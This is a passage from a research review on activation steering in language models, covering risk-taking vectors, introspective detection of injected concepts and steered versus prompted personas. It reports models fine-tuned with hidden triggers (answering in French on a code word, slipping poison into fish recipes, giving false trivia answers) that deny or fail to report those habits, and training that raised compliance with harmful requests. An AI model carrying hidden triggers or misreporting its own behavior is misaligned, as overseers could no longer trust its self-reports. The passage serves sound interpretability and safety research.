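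They measured behavior with the Columbia Card Task and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. For self-report, they used DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, and a standard Big Five questionnaire. They compared the Big Five answers with the typical profile of human risk-takers, who tend to score higher on openness and extraversion and lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In every test, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, without letting it write anything first.

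The researchers steered the models toward risk and then away from it, and measured the difference between the two results. They compared this difference with the spread produced by eight random vectors per model. They counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed, and the median effect measured in the same standard deviations.

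| Source of the vector | Example of the source | Behavior | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | 11 of 16 passed, median 6.2 | 24 of 32 passed, median 33.4 on DOSPERT and 6.9 on the Big Five |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | Card-game positions where the model turns over many cards, minus those where it turns over few | 16 of 16 passed, median 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent, median 1.8 |
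| Descriptions of a risk-taker (3 methods) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | None of 24 passed, median 0.7 | Median 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (2 methods) | "open-minded, imaginative, curious" | None of 16 passed, median 0.4 | Median 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of a person (the last two rows) changed self-report in 31 of 40 cases but changed behavior in none. The steered models described themselves as bolder but played the games as before. The third row includes the persona-vector method, so this failure applies directly to the usual way of steering a trait.

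Weak steering doesn't explain the failure, because the average behavioral effect of these vectors never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations, even at up to eight times the main strength. The games also weren't too hard to influence, because vectors derived from the model's own choices changed behavior in every case.

But those vectors don't seem to represent a taste for risk either. A vector built from one game kept only 7 percent of its effect on the other. Kocielnik and colleagues built the vectors from the difference between a model's bold and timid positions. A model presumably turns over more cards when the odds are good, so that difference may represent favorable odds instead of boldness. If so, a steered model would overestimate its odds. That would also explain why its self-description barely changed, since a player can misjudge the odds without thinking of itself as a gambler.

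The task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they changed both measures. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that part of the behavioral effect came from surface cues. "Flip as many cards as possible" asks for risk, but it also asks for a large number. They built twelve vectors for such cues, covering quantities, task wording, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed them from each steering vector:

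*v*′ = *v* − Σ (*v* · *q*ᵢ) *q*ᵢ

The *q*ᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the cues. Each term is the component of *v* along one of them, and subtracting these terms leaves *v*′ with no component in any cue direction.

After this removal, the task-instruction vectors kept 32 percent of their effect on behavior and no longer passed the random-vector test at any strength. Removing the quantity cues caused most of the loss. The own-choice vectors kept 74 percent of their effect on behavior, and all the vectors that changed self-report kept about 65 percent of their effect on self-report.

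Removing "more" may remove too much. In both games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so the removal also takes out part of what the instruction asked for. The researchers acknowledge that quantity cues may express part of the intended strategy. To separate risk-taking from a preference for larger numbers, an experimenter would need a game in which the riskier choice is sometimes the smaller number.

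### Separate directions for reporting and choosing

Vectors that changed the model's self-reported taste for risk were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its choices. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.41 higher between two vectors that changed the same measure than between two that changed different ones. If a single internal taste for risk produced both the self-reports and the choices, the two kinds of vector should have overlapped more.

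Kocielnik and colleagues also removed from each behavior-changing vector everything it shared with the self-report families. The task-instruction and own-choice vectors kept 97 and 92 percent of their behavioral effects, respectively. The reverse operation left the effect of the task instructions on self-report intact. The little that the vectors had in common therefore does not explain these effects.

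The researchers could then combine a behavior vector *B* with a self-report vector *S*, both scaled to a length of one:

*v* = (1 − *b*) · *B* ± *b* · *S*

Here *b* sets how much of the mixture goes to self-report. With a plus sign, behavior and self-report moved in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases, ranging from 69 to 89 percent across models. For example, a model might rate itself as more cautious while taking more risk by turning over more cards. These percentages reflect only the direction of each change, not its size.

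The models' choices and self-reports were not completely independent. In Ministral, the opposing mixtures reached their target 29 percentage points less often than the matching ones, although Qwen showed no difference. Opposition was harder to produce when the behavior vector also shifted self-report in the same direction as behavior. This is some evidence that choices and self-reports are linked, but too weakly to prevent them from diverging.

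The study covers one trait in fairly small models, and each measurement is a single decision. Human risk-taking also varies by domain, and someone who is reckless with cards may be careful about their health, so an effect that doesn't carry over between two gambling games doesn't by itself rule out a disposition. The stronger evidence against a disposition is that trait descriptions didn't change behavior in either game.

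The vectors that Liu and colleagues built from reasons for everyday choices did change decisions in other kinds of task, and one of their models was also Llama-3.1-8B. The difference may come from the text used to build the vectors. A reason for leaving the spice jars jumbled is part of making a choice, whereas "seeks thrills" only describes a person. The altruism vector in *Persona Vectors in Games* fits this explanation, since it was built from answers to moral dilemmas and also changed behavior.

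The tests also differed in that the wording of Liu and colleagues' options could sway the choice, while choosing a number of cards involves no such wording. Running both sets of vectors on both sets of tests would show how much each difference matters. Until then, the risk study is strong evidence against using persona vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taker to change choices, but weaker evidence against using steering in general.

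### Removing a state while denying it

Self-report can also stay the same while behavior changes, especially when training has given the model a standard answer. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) studied whether models act on states that resemble feeling good or bad. It built a "valence" vector from short first-person passages about positive states, such as relief and contentment, minus passages about negative ones, such as dread and weariness. Valence is how positive or negative a state is, and the term needn't imply that the model feels anything.

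In each session, the model wrote six passages about its "present experience" in each of two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2. The researchers steered it while it wrote in one zone, then switched steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The model tended to choose zones with positive steering and avoid those with negative steering. But steering had also made the passages happier or gloomier, so the model could have been responding to its own words.

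A second version ruled this out. The model wrote every passage without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again and added the vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. The text was identical in every condition and steering was off when the model chose, so only the activations stored for the earlier tokens differed. The vector still shifted the choice, and stronger steering shifted it further. This held clearly in five of the seven models. Random vectors and vectors for ideas such as indoors and outdoors had much smaller effects.

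This is strong evidence that a steering vector can change a choice without inserting any vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the model acquired a trait, or even a state of its own. When the passages described visits by a woman called Maya, steering them changed the model's choice about as much as when they described visits by the model. It also changed the model's prediction of where a third person, who had visited neither zone, would go. The vector seems to have made the model treat the zone as good or bad for anyone.

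A third experiment gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" (the steering vector) to its next response and another that cleared it. The model cleared the adjustment on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering and 21 percent at half that strength. The rate was 4 to 5 percent with positive steering and about 7 percent with random vectors. The model showed no clear tendency to apply positive steering to itself.

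In one transcript, the model wrote that, as an AI, "I do not have personal experiences", and called the clearing tool in the same turn. Berg and Kaiser regard such statements as products of training, so they rely on behavior instead.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the model denied having experiences but didn't deny that it would remove the adjustment. Both the denial and the removal could be right. The model could also read its own gloomy sentences before choosing a tool, so this experiment, unlike the second, doesn't rule out that the model was reacting to them. A fairer test would be to ask the steered model how often it expects to use the tool, then compare its answer with how often it does.

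The effect on zone choices also depended on training. It was nearly absent in OLMo's base version and emerged mainly when its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The valence vector hardly changed between these stages. So the model seems to have represented good and bad states from early on, and later training seems to have made these representations affect its choices. A link between behavior and self-report might also need training.

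### Performing a behavior instead of reporting it

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests whether strengthening the activations behind a behavior makes a model describe it more readily. The experiment used versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden habits from fine-tuning, including one that answered in French whenever the prompt contained a particular code. The steering vector was the model's average activation at the end of its training prompts minus the average for ordinary prompts. Kutsyk and Zieliński then asked the model 100 general questions about itself, five times each.

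With the best steering settings, the model gave at least one clear English report of its French habit on 8 percent of the questions. Stronger steering made the model answer in French instead of reporting the habit. At one setting, 99.8 percent of the answers were in French, including one in which the model denied having any unusual characteristics. This answer is a clearer mismatch than the OLMo transcript because it displayed the behavior the model was denying.

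The researchers got far better results by training a LoRA to push the model's activations toward the same vector while the model practiced describing itself in coherent English. The model then reported the habit on 89 percent of the questions. It never reported the habit when trained toward a random vector, so the direction mattered. But the training examples also included openings that encourage disclosure, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", and the steered model was not given these in this test.

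The trained reports also changed as the model learned the habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the procedure at five points during the French fine-tuning. When the code still had little effect on the model's language, the model reported the habit on at most 8 percent of questions. Once the code reliably triggered French, the rate rose above 50 percent. If the reports had only repeated the training data, they should have appeared earlier, because the data was the same throughout.

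A related experiment used a model fine-tuned to name a city that was once German, such as Danzig, when asked for a place related to a number. Although its training data contained no nationalist text, the model began to produce text about German nationalism and the Nazi era unprompted. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed its activations on ordinary prompts, then added this difference back while the model described itself. The number of questions with a matching answer rose by three out of 12, or 25 percentage points.

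Many of these answers were only fragments on the right topic, such as "the German Reich. The one with the Sachsenburg". The judge model counted these fragments as self-reports, but they are more like the Golden Gate answers than descriptions of a habit. Similar injections didn't help two other models, one trained to slip poison into fish recipes and the other to give false answers to trivia questions. The poison model's score fell by 58 points.

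### Models that describe what training taught them

Fine-tuned models can describe themselves better, even without a special reporting LoRA. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked how they would describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models correctly answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mentions that another of their models, trained on insecure code, stated, "The code I write is insecure".

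A one-word self-description may have a lexical explanation. Training a model to prefer risky options might simply make the word "risk" more likely, including when the model describes itself. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes of the options. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy without seeing their own choices. This result is harder to explain lexically, because a general preference for certain words wouldn't produce the right numbers.

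Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later replicated the results on risk and code in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, and asked how small a change was enough to produce them. They also trained a model on a game called Make Me Say, in which it has to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first. A rank-1 LoRA on a single layer was enough. The risk model described itself as risk-seeking in every answer, and the code model described its code as insecure in 85 percent of answers. In the word game, 56 or 66 percent of answers were correct, depending on the word.

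They then replaced each LoRA with a single steering vector, which they trained to make the responses in the fine-tuning data more likely, rather than computing it by averaging activations. With the vector alone, the models described themselves as well as the fine-tuned ones did, scoring 100 percent for risk, 87 percent for code, and 61 and 66 percent for the two words. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* had already found the same for risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that describing a learned tendency relies partly on the same mechanism as noticing an inserted concept.

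A steering vector can produce a correct self-description if it comes from training, so the difference between steering and fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the contrast with the risk-taking study. Kocielnik and colleagues' own-choice vectors also came from decisions, yet they barely affected self-report. A trained vector has to produce the right choice across many examples, so it is more likely to capture the preference for risk that the examples share. But a vector averaged over positions in one card game can capture anything that distinguishes those positions.

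The questions may also account for part of the difference. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their risk model for one-word answers to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that favors risk vocabulary would do well on such questions, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* found that vectors from safely trained models did favor words for caution. DOSPERT's questions are about particular activities, so a bias toward the word "risk" would help less. When they steered the model, Bozoukov and colleagues scored only its self-descriptions, so their results don't show whether its choices changed by a matching amount.

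The vectors also transferred poorly between behaviors. The risk vector made the code model describe its code as insecure in only about 20 percent of answers, and the code vector made the risk model call itself risk-seeking in about 10 percent. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Training therefore seems to teach a model to report one particular habit rather than give it a general ability to observe itself.

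Blandfort and Pawar reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior in the records, but the gains didn't extend broadly to other behaviors. The training also changed the behavior itself, so each model was partly describing its earlier version.

Fine-tuned models can also fail to report a habit that appears only under special conditions. When Kutsyk and Zieliński asked the poison, trivia and German-city models about themselves without any added help, none gave a correct report. The researchers suggest that general questions lead a model to repeat the standard claims from its character training, such as being helpful and harmless, even after later training has made those claims false.

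## Can a steered model tell that a concept has been inserted?

Some steered models can tell that a concept has been inserted, but not reliably. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and several smaller models did so in most trials after special training. However, the models may detect only that something is unusual, not that it came from outside.

People usually treat their traits, such as caution, as their own. If a steered model identified its caution as foreign, that would be some reason to doubt that the vector had given it a trait. But most of the experiments insert concepts such as bread, so they provide only indirect evidence about traits.

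### The injection test

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a steering vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
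3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the vector from just before this question to the end of the answer.
4. Repeat the conversation without the vector. If the model still claims to detect something, that is a false alarm.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by reading its own strange output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

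With 50 concepts, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, and they gave no false alarms in 100 trials. When the vector was too weak, the model usually did not detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the answer, as the bridge did in Golden Gate Claude's answers. Under a strong "vegetables" vector, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In some failures, the concept affected only the wording. For example, a model steered toward "ocean" denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

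The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 percent of steered trials and 20 percent of unsteered ones. But only two of the 50 steered answers suggested that it had detected the concept. This test is closer to ordinary steering, where nobody tells the model to look for a vector.

### Accepting an inserted word as intended

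In another of Lindsey's experiments, an inserted concept made the model treat someone else's word as its own. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey wrote the answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Without the insertion, Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it.

Lindsey then added the bread vector while the model processed the original sentence, before the answer. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes claimed it had meant to say the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding a vector for a different word did not have this effect, nor did adding the bread vector only after the answer. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant to say the word by comparing the word with its earlier activations.

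A model may report an inserted concept as an intrusion when asked about intrusions, but accept it as its own intention when asked about a word it appears to have said. The two effects were strongest at different layers, which suggests they rely on different mechanisms.

### Is naming the concept only a likelier word?

A steering vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to write that word. Once the model has written "The thought is about", it will probably write "bread" next, whether or not it has noticed anything. This objection seems largely right about the model's ability to name the inserted concept.

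Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen answered "apple" in 75 percent of its 4,733 wrong guesses, whatever concept had been injected. When the researchers stopped steering just before the answer, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the vector had been added at a later layer. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. These results fit a model that detects a disturbance, guesses the concept, and sometimes names the right one because steering keeps pushing it toward that word.

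Detection is harder to explain this way, because a bread vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes". But it might still make "yes" more likely, as Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found with injected vectors in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. At one setting, the model appeared to detect injections with 97 percent accuracy, but the vector increased the likelihood of "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in this model.

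Lindsey found that the steering vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. The model also did not seem to claim it had detected a concept just so it could talk about it, since its detection rate was still 18 percent when the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that were stranger and closer to the original question. They asked the steered Qwen model whether someone had injected a thought into another model, and at many layers it answered yes as often as it did when asked about itself. Even at the layers where the two rates differed most, it was biased toward answering yes. At one setting, it answered yes in 29 percent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered yes more often to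 the original question at those layers, so this bias explains only part of its detection.

Other experiments avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the complete yes-bias, chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time (chance is 10 percent), but only when they added the vector in the first few layers.

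In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ten single tokens and allowed the answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no output of its own to read. Three models found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, and neither did placing the concept words in the text. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the test. With the digit labels shuffled, Llama named a position in 87 percent of runs where nothing had been inserted.

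In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question. They added it only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange with prewritten text, so the vector could affect the answer only through stored activations. By default, the vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but when the prompt included a document on how models might access their earlier activations, the probability rose from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. The vector barely changed the probability of "yes" for questions with obvious answers. It changed that probability by up to 26 points for questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so uncertainty may explain part of the effect.

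They also had the model pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Its choice, read with the logit lens near the end of the model, was right 89 percent of the time for "death" and 86 percent for "truth", but never for "bread" or "cats". Because the answer was a number, directly making the word "death" more likely could not produce the right one. Lederman and Mahowald object that the stored activations might still make "death" stand out in the list without the model recognizing that anyone had inserted it.

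### Unusual or foreign?

These controls show that some models respond to the disturbance itself, not just to a push toward certain words, but the models may not recognize it as an intervention on their activations. In the standard test, every steered trial is also unusual, so a model that reports anything unusual will pass.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated these possibilities in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the standard test, often reported injections in these trials too. The models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer.

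A model may flag a preoccupation whether it came from steering or prompting, so flagging a steered one doesn't show that steering is more foreign to the model than prompting. Singh and colleagues conclude only that passing the standard test is not enough to demonstrate introspection, not that models lack it.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. At the main setting, the model detected 39 percent of injections with no false alarms. The paper describes two groups of components in the MLPs. "Gate" features make the model answer "No" and are most active when the model is not steered. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress the gates, and enough suppression allows the model to answer "Yes."

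The researchers tested this by resetting about 200 gate features to their unsteered values while leaving the vector on. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the reset lowered the rate at which it named the concept only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. This again suggests that naming the concept is largely a separate process from detecting the vector.

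Single attention heads made little difference in that study. Zou and colleagues selected heads together in groups of 32 and found that some groups control whether a model reports a position at all, while one or two heads in a later layer help select which position. The results may differ because of the task, since finding a position requires moving information between tokens, which attention does.

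Whether a model reports a vector also depends on its training. Before assistant training, Gemma claimed to detect thoughts in about 40 percent of trials, with or without a vector. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some of this training seems to suppress detection. When the researchers removed the direction behind Gemma's refusals, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

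They then trained a single bias vector, a steering vector that is always on, to improve the reports. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, with no false alarms. The researchers think the bias vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already registers. If so, a model's failure to mention a steering vector is weak evidence that it didn't register it.

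### Training models to notice steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRAs to train seven models to detect and name inserted concepts. The training data included random vectors, runs without a vector, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent correctly, with no false alarms. Without this training, the seven models detected between 0 and 8 percent.

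Training did not teach the models to notice every kind of steering. Rivera and Africa made new vectors with ten other methods, matched their lengths, and tested them on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how detection depended on the cosine similarity between the new vectors and the kind used in training.

| How the vector was made | Cosine with training vectors | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
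| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had learned to recognize only certain directions rather than disturbances in general, so a detector trained on nouns could miss a persona vector that points in a different direction.

Detection didn't help the models resist steering either. When Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, each trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its original version did, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models produce nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended answer. The training also weakened safety, raising Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 percent even without steering.

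### A state that changes choices without being reported

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, came closer to testing a trait by inserting a "pain" vector, made from descriptions of pain minus matched descriptions of other states. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in about 80 percent of trials under the pain vector and 29 percent under a sadness vector.

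Yet the models named pain in at most 1.9 percent of reports when the vector was on during both question and answer, at about the strength earlier work had used to change behavior. Their activations contained the information, since a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in them at least 98 percent of the time. LoRA training also taught the models to report the right state on every new task.

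At a higher steering strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 38 percent of its reports about itself. But it named pain just as often when judging neutral passages written by someone else, so these reports are no evidence that it had detected anything about itself. The evidence was somewhat stronger for sadness and fear, which some models named more often in themselves than in the neutral passages.

### What detection implies about a trait

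A model that detects a steering vector may still have the trait the vector is meant to instill. Someone who knows that a pill is making them calm can still be calm, and will probably act calmly. In Rivera and Africa's experiment, models trained to detect vectors were no better at resisting them. So a model's report that something feels inserted can't replace a test of its choices.

A model's failure to report a steered trait doesn't show that the trait is integrated either. The pain vector changed Qwen's behavior without appearing in its reports, and a learned habit of answering "No" can hide a disturbance the model has detected. OLMo tends to clear negative steering, which shows that a model can counteract a vector's effects but not that it can identify their source.

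Detecting an inserted concept would count against integration if detection changed the vector's effect on the model's behavior. An experimenter could insert a caution vector, ask the model whether anything is influencing its decisions, and then give it a series of gambles. If the model took more risks after noticing the influence, it would be treating the caution as something to correct for. As a control, the experimenter should ask the same question without the vector, because the question alone might change how the model gambles.

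## How does a steered persona compare with a prompted one?

Ordinary steering usually produces a weaker persona than prompting does, and it damages coherence and accuracy more. The gap is smallest for personality traits and much larger for identities such as Marie Curie. Steering can match or beat prompting when experimenters train it to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. But nearly all these comparisons rely on scored text or questionnaire answers, so they are weak evidence of which method changes a model's choices more.

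### Prior and evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) proposes that steering and prompting both change how strongly a model believes that a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies. "Belief" here means only a probability that the researchers infer from the model's answers. In the paper's Bayesian account, steering changes the prior, which is the probability before any evidence, and examples of the persona in the prompt add evidence.

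The theory predicts the log-odds of the persona. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers in line with the persona, divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log-odds = *b* + *k* · *a* + *g* · *N*ᵖ

Here *b* is the starting value, which is well below zero for a persona the model would rarely adopt. The steering strength is *a*, and each unit of it has effect *k*. *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *g* scales their effect. The exponent *p* is less than 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

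Suppose *b* is −4, *k* is 2, *g* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, which makes the evidence grow with the square root of the number of examples. The model then answers in line with the persona at these rates:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering strength of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

Steering alone has the same effect as four examples. But to reach 50 percent, the unsteered model needs 16 examples and the steered model needs only 4, so the same vector replaces 12 examples. It replaces more because later examples add less. Near 50 percent, a small change in steering or the prompt can switch the model's usual answer.

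Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas that safety training suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether a statement was something it would say, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona. The matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only favored one of these words would have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

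After its four constants were fitted for each persona, the formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples the model needed to reach a probability of 50 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. The formula also worked for a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news.

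The formula failed at high steering strengths, where answers drifted toward an even split between "Yes" and "No" however many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The formula was also less accurate for traits the model already claimed, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87. It describes averages over many questions better than individual answers.

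These answers are self-reports, which limits what the theory can explain. The prompts in Han et al. and the trait-description vectors in Kocielnik et al. both changed questionnaire answers but barely changed behavior. The formula could therefore accurately predict which statements a model will endorse without predicting what it will choose.

The formula also doesn't show that steering and prompting work by the same mechanism. Two painkillers can add to each other's effect while acting on different parts of the body. The theory does predict that if steering only shifts the prior, enough examples of the opposite behavior should cancel it. Experimenters could compare this resistance with what happens when they order a persona to break character.

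### Similar answers from different activations

A steered model and a prompted one may give the same answers from different internal states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under certain assumptions that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt can reproduce, and they illustrate the result in three widely used models. They warn that even if a model is easy to steer, a prompt may not be able to make it behave the same way.

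This result doesn't contradict Bigelow and colleagues, whose theory concerns the output. An exact match is also a very strict standard. Even two prompts that request the same persona in different words produce different activations, but that doesn't mean they create different kinds of persona. How much the activations differ, and where, is more informative than whether they match exactly.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when steering can match a prompt's effect at a single attention head. Adding a word to the prompt gives the head another token to attend to, while steering changes an existing token. Under fairly general conditions, adding some vector to the existing token gives the head exactly the same output as adding the word would.

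But the proof derives this vector for one particular state of the token that attends to the prompt. The vector is also exact for some other states, and the error grows with distance from them. Longer prompts add more conditions, which makes a lasting match harder. So steering can reproduce a small part of what a prompt does, but the proof doesn't show that a persona vector reproduces a prompt's effect throughout the model.

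### Where in the text a prompt acts

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured what a prompt does at each token. They had a model write an answer while following a persona instruction. Then they ran the finished answer through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Since the answer was the same both times, the difference at each token shows how strongly the instruction affected the model there.

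The prompt's effect varied widely across tokens. When the instruction called for sycophancy, the effect was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become either more or less sycophantic, but close to zero at many other tokens. This suggests that the prompt has the most influence where the next part of the answer is being determined, though a difference in activations doesn't by itself show what function that difference serves in the model.

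Heyman and Vandeputte then built a form of steering that imitates this pattern:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* · *s*(*h*) · *v*

The new term, *s*(*h*), is a strength that a small formula calculates from the activations at each token. It can be zero, which leaves the token unchanged. They trained both the formula and the vector to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones, using only answers in which the prompt produced the trait.

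They tested the method on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Since stronger steering usually raises the trait score but lowers coherence, they compared the methods when each was as coherent as prompting. The table shows the average trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
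| Trained to imitate a prompt, one layer, same strength at every token | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt, one layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt, all layers, same strength at every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

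At a fixed coherence of 80, ordinary steering did better, scoring 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8 on the three models. One-layer steering with varying strengths scored 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3.

Varying the steering strength by token clearly helped when steering was limited to one layer. Steering at all layers helped more, and varying the strength then made little difference. This may be because later layers seem to redistribute the effect of uniform steering toward the tokens where a prompt would have acted. After ordinary steering at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the activations at that layer resembled the prompted ones even less than unsteered activations did, but some layers later they had moved closer to the prompted pattern.

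Steering could imitate a prompt closely. From layer 10 onward, the all-layer version with varying strengths differed less from a sycophancy prompt than other sycophancy prompts did. But this does little to show whether steering can produce anything deeper than a prompted persona, because the vector copies the prompt's effect. If the prompt changes a model's manner but not its choices, the vector will probably do the same.

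Heyman and Vandeputte also tested instructions about format, such as writing without commas. A prompt beat every steering method in two of four models, by 14 points in the largest. Some of these instructions include a detail that a single vector can't carry, such as how many sections to divide the answer into. On the instructions without such details, the best steering method beat prompting in three of the four models.

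Combining steering with a prompt worked better than using a prompt alone, although coherence fell in some models. Gemma-2-2B followed 66.8 percent of format instructions with a prompt alone and 83.2 percent with a prompt plus one-layer steering of varying strength. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' claim that the effects of prompting and steering add up.

### Personality traits and public figures

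In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering and prompting across 50 behaviors. They built the vectors with the persona-vector method and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. To prompt the model, they told it who or what it was and then asked the question. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

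Steering and prompting scored similarly on personality traits (90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting) and on misaligned behaviors such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 and 69.4). But steering scored much lower than prompting on persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates (67.1 and 88.7). The gap was widest for public figures such as Marie Curie and Albert Einstein (51.4 and 89.1).

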